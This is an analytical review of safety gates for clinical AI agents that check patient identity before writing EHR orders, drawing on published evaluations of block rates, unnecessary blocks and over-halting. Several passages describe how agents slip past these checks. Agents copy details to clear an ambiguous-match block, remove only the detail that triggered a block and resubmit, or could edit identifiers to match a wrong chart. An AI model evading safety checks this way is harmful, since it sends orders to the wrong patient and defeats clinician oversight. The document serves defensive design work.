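The gate requires every request to name a patient. It blocks a search for potassium results with an empty patient field, which might return other people's results, and an order with no patient. It lets through an order for the wrong John Smith, because his ID is also valid. For orders, the code checks only for the text "Patient/", so it would also accept "Patient/UNKNOWN", one of the failures that Moll and colleagues listed.

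When a patient search returns several people, the agent is only allowed to run another patient search. This stops it from taking the first of two John Smiths, but it can still copy the birth date from the first row, search again and get a single result. The block also ends if the new search finds nobody, so a misspelt name would clear it and leave the agent free to pick either man from the earlier list.

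The agent may write only to a patient it has already retrieved. An order for "Patient/UNKNOWN" or for an ID the agent made up should fail this check. But a patient counts as retrieved after appearing in any search result, so the check would allow an order for the wrong John Smith in a list of two, or for a patient whose chart the agent opened by mistake.

Before any write, the agent must restate the patient's MRN and date of birth, and the user must confirm them. A clinician who knows that the intended John Smith was born in 1958 can then stop an order for the one born in 1985. But if the agent copies the details from the instruction while the wrong chart is open, the clinician will see the correct details and confirm, and the order will go to the wrong man. According to the comments in the code, the rule doesn't compare the restated MRN with the patient in the order. According to the same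 comments, Hong and colleagues used a separate tool to show the user the MRN and date of birth. This is safer if the tool takes them from the record that the order will change.

The gate limits each session to one patient, the first one the agent refers to. This stops the agent from accidentally switching to another patient's chart partway through a task. But if the agent opens the wrong John Smith's chart first, the gate allows an order for him and blocks the agent from switching to the right John Smith, so the agent can correct its mistake only in a new session.

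None of the five rules compares the patient in the order with the patient in the clinician's original request. The confirmation rule comes closest, but it leaves the comparison to the clinician.

### Results on the MedAgentBench tasks

Hong and colleagues ran GPT-5 on all 300 tasks under three conditions. The agent wrote its own GET and POST requests in the first, used eight ready-made tools with fixed input fields in the second, and used those eight tools with the gate added in the third. Mondl and colleagues later replayed recorded runs from the same three conditions through their broader set of rules.

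| Tools | Tasks that broke one of the 23 coded rules | Tasks completed | Runs with a write that the broader rules blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-written requests | 39% | 64% | 89 of 89 |
| Eight fixed tools | 23% | 59% | 79 of 84 |
| Eight fixed tools with the gate | 0% | 67% | 85 of 86 |

The violation count is zero by design, because the software rejects every call that would count as a violation. The gate didn't reduce the number of completed tasks. Using the eight fixed tools, GPT-5 completed 67 percent of tasks with the gate and 59 percent without it, a difference that is unlikely to be chance (p < 0.01). The gated agent also did slightly better than the one that wrote its own requests, but that gap could be chance (p = 0.27).

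Recordings of the runs suggest that error messages contributed to the improvement. When a call was blocked, the agent received a message explaining the problem and could correct the call and try again instead of finishing with a wrong result. The 23 rules cover much more than patient identity, and Hong and colleagues don't report results for the identity rules separately, so the effect of those rules alone is unknown.

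The broader rules blocked between 94 and 100 percent of the runs that tried to write. They also blocked all 99 such runs in a second set of tasks, in which the user tried to manipulate the agent. The restate-and-confirm rule fired 416 times, as did a rule about confirming the content of an order, which depends on the same yes-or-no value. The rule against writing to a patient the agent had never retrieved fired 175 times, and the one-patient rule fired 50 times. The rule that every request must name a patient fired 11 times for reading and 4 for writing.

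### Whether the confirmation rule halts too often

A gate that blocks nearly every write looks like a clear case of over-halting. In the original design of Jiang and colleagues, the agent could not ask for confirmation because it could only read, write or finish. Hong and colleagues added a simulated user, an AI model that held the patient's details, so an agent in their runs could have asked, and the policy in its prompt told it to. The lack of anyone to ask therefore doesn't explain the blocked writes in those runs.

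Replaying the runs probably explains more, because Mondl and colleagues applied their rules to calls that agents had already made, so an agent couldn't respond to a block by asking the user. Suppose an agent tried to write, got an error from Hong and colleagues' gate, obtained the confirmation and then wrote successfully. That run would still count as blocked if one blocked call is enough. This could explain how the broader rules blocked 85 of 86 runs in the condition where agents completed the most tasks.

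Rules unrelated to identity also blocked many writes. One rejects any referral or test order with a priority other than "stat", meaning immediate, and it fired 280 times. Another forbids "stat" unless the user has asked for urgency, so a routine order can satisfy both rules only if it omits the priority. A third blocks every call after a tool error and fired 346 times, although Hong and colleagues attribute their agent's better results to retrying after an error.

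A live gate would not prevent 94 to 100 percent of orders, because a missing confirmation would usually lead to just one question. But the rule still causes over-halting, because it requires that question before every write, however clear the instruction. If an agent chose the wrong patient in one write in 1,000, clinicians would answer 1,000 questions to catch one error. Clinicians already override many of the alerts they see, so they would probably soon confirm without reading. Mondl and colleagues don't report how many of the 416 blocked writes were for the wrong patient, but there were probably few, because most of the tasks gave the MRN as text.

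The gate could instead require confirmation only when software finds a reason for doubt, such as a mismatched MRN, and let other writes through.

The rule about retrieving the patient first is much easier to satisfy. Some tasks, such as recording a blood pressure the clinician has just measured, include the MRN and don't require the agent to read anything, so many of the 175 blocks may have stopped a write to the right patient. But the agent can clear the block with a single lookup, which takes none of the clinician's time and returns a name and date of birth to compare with the instruction.

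The rule for several matches is missing from the published table of firings, which suggests that it never fired. The tasks offered few chances for it to fire, because Jiang and colleagues generated the names of their 100 patients with software, and the example of a task that starts from a name also includes the date of birth. There may have been no ambiguous match to stop, or the rule may not work. Finding out would require a test with at least two patients called John Smith and an instruction that fits both.

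### How many blocks are unnecessary

Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, classified every blocked action as justified or unnecessary. They built a simulated radiology department at the Charité hospital in Berlin, with 48 invented cases. They also made a second version of 43 cases, adding a misleading statement such as a transfer letter that named the wrong side of the body. Six agents recorded findings, prepared drafts for tumour boards and updated follow-up plans. Each agent attempted all 91 versions under each of three sets of safeguards, for a total of 1,638 attempts in October 2026.

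| Safeguards | Attempts with a serious error | Tasks completed correctly | Blocked actions | Unnecessary blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic permissions and system checks | 19.4% | 60.1% | none counted | none counted |
| The same plus 11 fixed rules | 16.7% | 63.4% | 196 | 64% |
| The same plus rules and an AI checker | 13.2% | 64.9% | 595 | 68% |

The fixed rules alone may have had no effect, since the 95 percent confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 6.1 percentage points to a rise of 0.5. Together, the rules and the AI checker lowered serious errors by 6.2 points, with an interval from 3.0 to 9.5.

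These figures don't isolate the effect of an identity check, because the software checked that each action was consistent about the patient under all three sets of safeguards, and each case had only one patient. The added rule closest to an identity check required every cited document to belong to the same patient and the same examination. In one attempt, GLM-5.3 was summarising a CT scan and included a finding from the previous day's chest X-ray, with a note that someone had already communicated it. The rule blocked the summary, and the agent removed the finding. Without the block, a reader might have thought that someone had already told the referring doctor about the dangerous blood clot in the lung that the CT scan showed.

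Unnecessary blocks did little harm in this study because the agent could revise each blocked action twice without involving a person. If each block had gone to a clinician instead, about two in three of those interruptions would have been unnecessary. A single rule caused half of the unnecessary blocks from the fixed rules (63 of 125) because it rejected any claim about a status that had no defined check. An identity gate can avoid that problem by testing only a few named identifiers.

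A serious error remained in 41 of the 170 attempts with at least one justified block. Some agents removed only the detail that had triggered the block and resubmitted the rest. An agent that gets a message about an MRN mismatch could similarly change the MRN in its own summary and try again with the wrong chart still open. The gate therefore has to use a copy of the request that the agent can't edit.

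### A gate for an agent that works through the screen

An order sent through FHIR contains the patient's ID, so a gate can read it directly. A click contains only coordinates, so the gate has to check separately whose chart is open before it lets an agent click "Sign".

| Step | What the software does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the task | Saves the name and MRN from the clinician's request | Design reasoning |
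| Agent proposes the final click | Holds the click until the check is complete | Tested in phone apps |
| Just before the click | Reads the patient banner again | Tested for changes on a desktop screen, but not for patient identity |
| Comparison | Compares the banner with the saved request | Tested on recorded FHIR runs, with MRNs as text |
| After the click | Reads the patient's name and MRN on the saved order | Design reasoning |
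| Every step | Logs what it read and what it decided | Design reasoning |

No study discussed here has tested the whole sequence in an EHR.

Software that holds an agent's click until the patient is confirmed must be able to tell a signature from a harmless click. *Safeguarding Mobile GUI Agent via Logic-based Action Verification* (Lee, Im and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for phone apps. An AI model turns the user's instruction into conditions, for example that the restaurant must be "R" and the time before 7 pm. When the agent proposes an action, code inside the app reports what the action would change, and a fixed program checks this against the conditions before the action runs. Across 300 instructions in 18 apps, the system was correct in 94.3 to 98.3 percent of cases using GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

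A patient gate could do better than that, because software can copy a name and an MRN without an AI model. For the sample task, the gate would require the open chart to belong to John Smith, MRN 10482207. But the phone system needed about ten extra lines of code in each app. An EHR vendor would have to provide something similar, or the gate would have to recognise the "Sign" button and the banner from the screen.

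### Reading the banner again

The screen can change while the agent is deciding what to do. In *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, Xu (2026) measured an average of 6.5 seconds (range 3.2 to 13.2) between an agent's screenshot and its click across ten desktop tasks. That is long enough for a patient list to re-sort or for another chart to come to the front. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) notes that web pages routinely make small changes like these while they load, even when nobody interferes.

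Xu also tested a check that compares the screen and the open windows with their earlier state just before each click. It took less than 0.1 seconds, caught all 180 deliberate changes to the desktop in one set of trials and raised no false alarms. But it missed almost all changes to web pages that were not visible.

Rereading the banner should therefore add little delay if the software can get it as text, though having a separate model transcribe an image would take longer. The check has to read the identifiers in the banner because only they can reveal that the wrong John Smith's chart has been open from the start. Comparing screenshots would miss this mistake, since the screen has not changed.

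When several charts are open, the check has to read the patient banner in the window that will receive the click. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) describes software that could help, because it sends an action only if it can bring the intended window to the front. It then returns a new image of that window, which in an EHR could show whether the order was saved for the right patient. The image would come too late to prevent a mistaken order, but someone could still cancel the order before the laboratory acts on it.

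### Comparing the banner with the original request

Suppose a clinician asks for a potassium test for John Smith, MRN 10482207, but the agent opens the chart of another John Smith and describes its task as "potassium test for John Smith, MRN 10462207". A gate that compares this description with the chart's banner will find a match, because the agent copied the number from the banner. The gate would catch the error if it compared the banner with the clinician's request instead. Requiring clinicians to re-enter identifiers has the same weakness, because they can copy them from the open chart.

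*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) provides the best evidence for checking against the original task. Ghafouri copied correct runs on the tasks of Jiang and colleagues and introduced one error into each copy. In 60 of the copies, the error was a request that used another real patient's MRN. A rule-based program caught all 60, and six AI models acting as judges caught 98 percent on average.

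This test was easier than one in a hospital would be. The MRNs were text, the substituted numbers didn't have to resemble the originals, and the checks took place after the runs had ended. Ghafouri also included correct runs only if they passed the same program, so the study can't show how often the program would block a correct action.

An AI judge is less suitable than an exact comparison as the main check on identity, because wrong-patient errors are rare. Ghafouri calculated that if 1 percent of runs contained an error of any kind, only 25 percent of the best judge's warnings would be correct. This judge raised false alarms on about 3 percent of correct runs. At Montefiore's rate of 76 events per 100,000 orders, only about one warning in 40 would be correct, even if the judge caught every error. An exact comparison raises no false alarms if the software has read both text strings correctly.

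The gate is limited by the identifiers in the clinician's request. If the request gives only the name "John Smith", both patients with that name pass. The gate should therefore require a second identifier from the request, and the agent should ask for one if it is missing. The clinician's reply then becomes part of the saved request, word for word rather than as the agent's summary. If the request itself contains another patient's MRN, as in HSIB's investigation, the gate can catch the error only by also comparing the name or date of birth.

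### Logging the evidence and handling failures

The gate should write its own log so that nobody has to rely on the agent's account. The log should include the original request, a screenshot of the banner, the text the software read, the result of the comparison and the patient on the saved order. If a clinician confirmed the patient, it should also include the question and the answer. A hospital can use these records to count unnecessary blocks as well as errors.

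Ghafouri's results support recording what the EHR displayed or returned rather than the agent's explanation. AI judges that saw only the final answer couldn't tell faulty runs from correct ones. They did much better when they saw the EHR's replies. Adding the agent's reasoning didn't improve their overall performance further, and it made them worse at noticing values the agent had misreported.

The gate can also fail, for example when a pop-up covers the banner or the connection to the EHR drops. Mondl and colleagues recommend blocking the action when this happens. That is the safer choice for a drug order, but a change in the banner's layout could then stop every order from every agent at once. Clinicians need to know immediately if that happens and be able to place urgent orders themselves.
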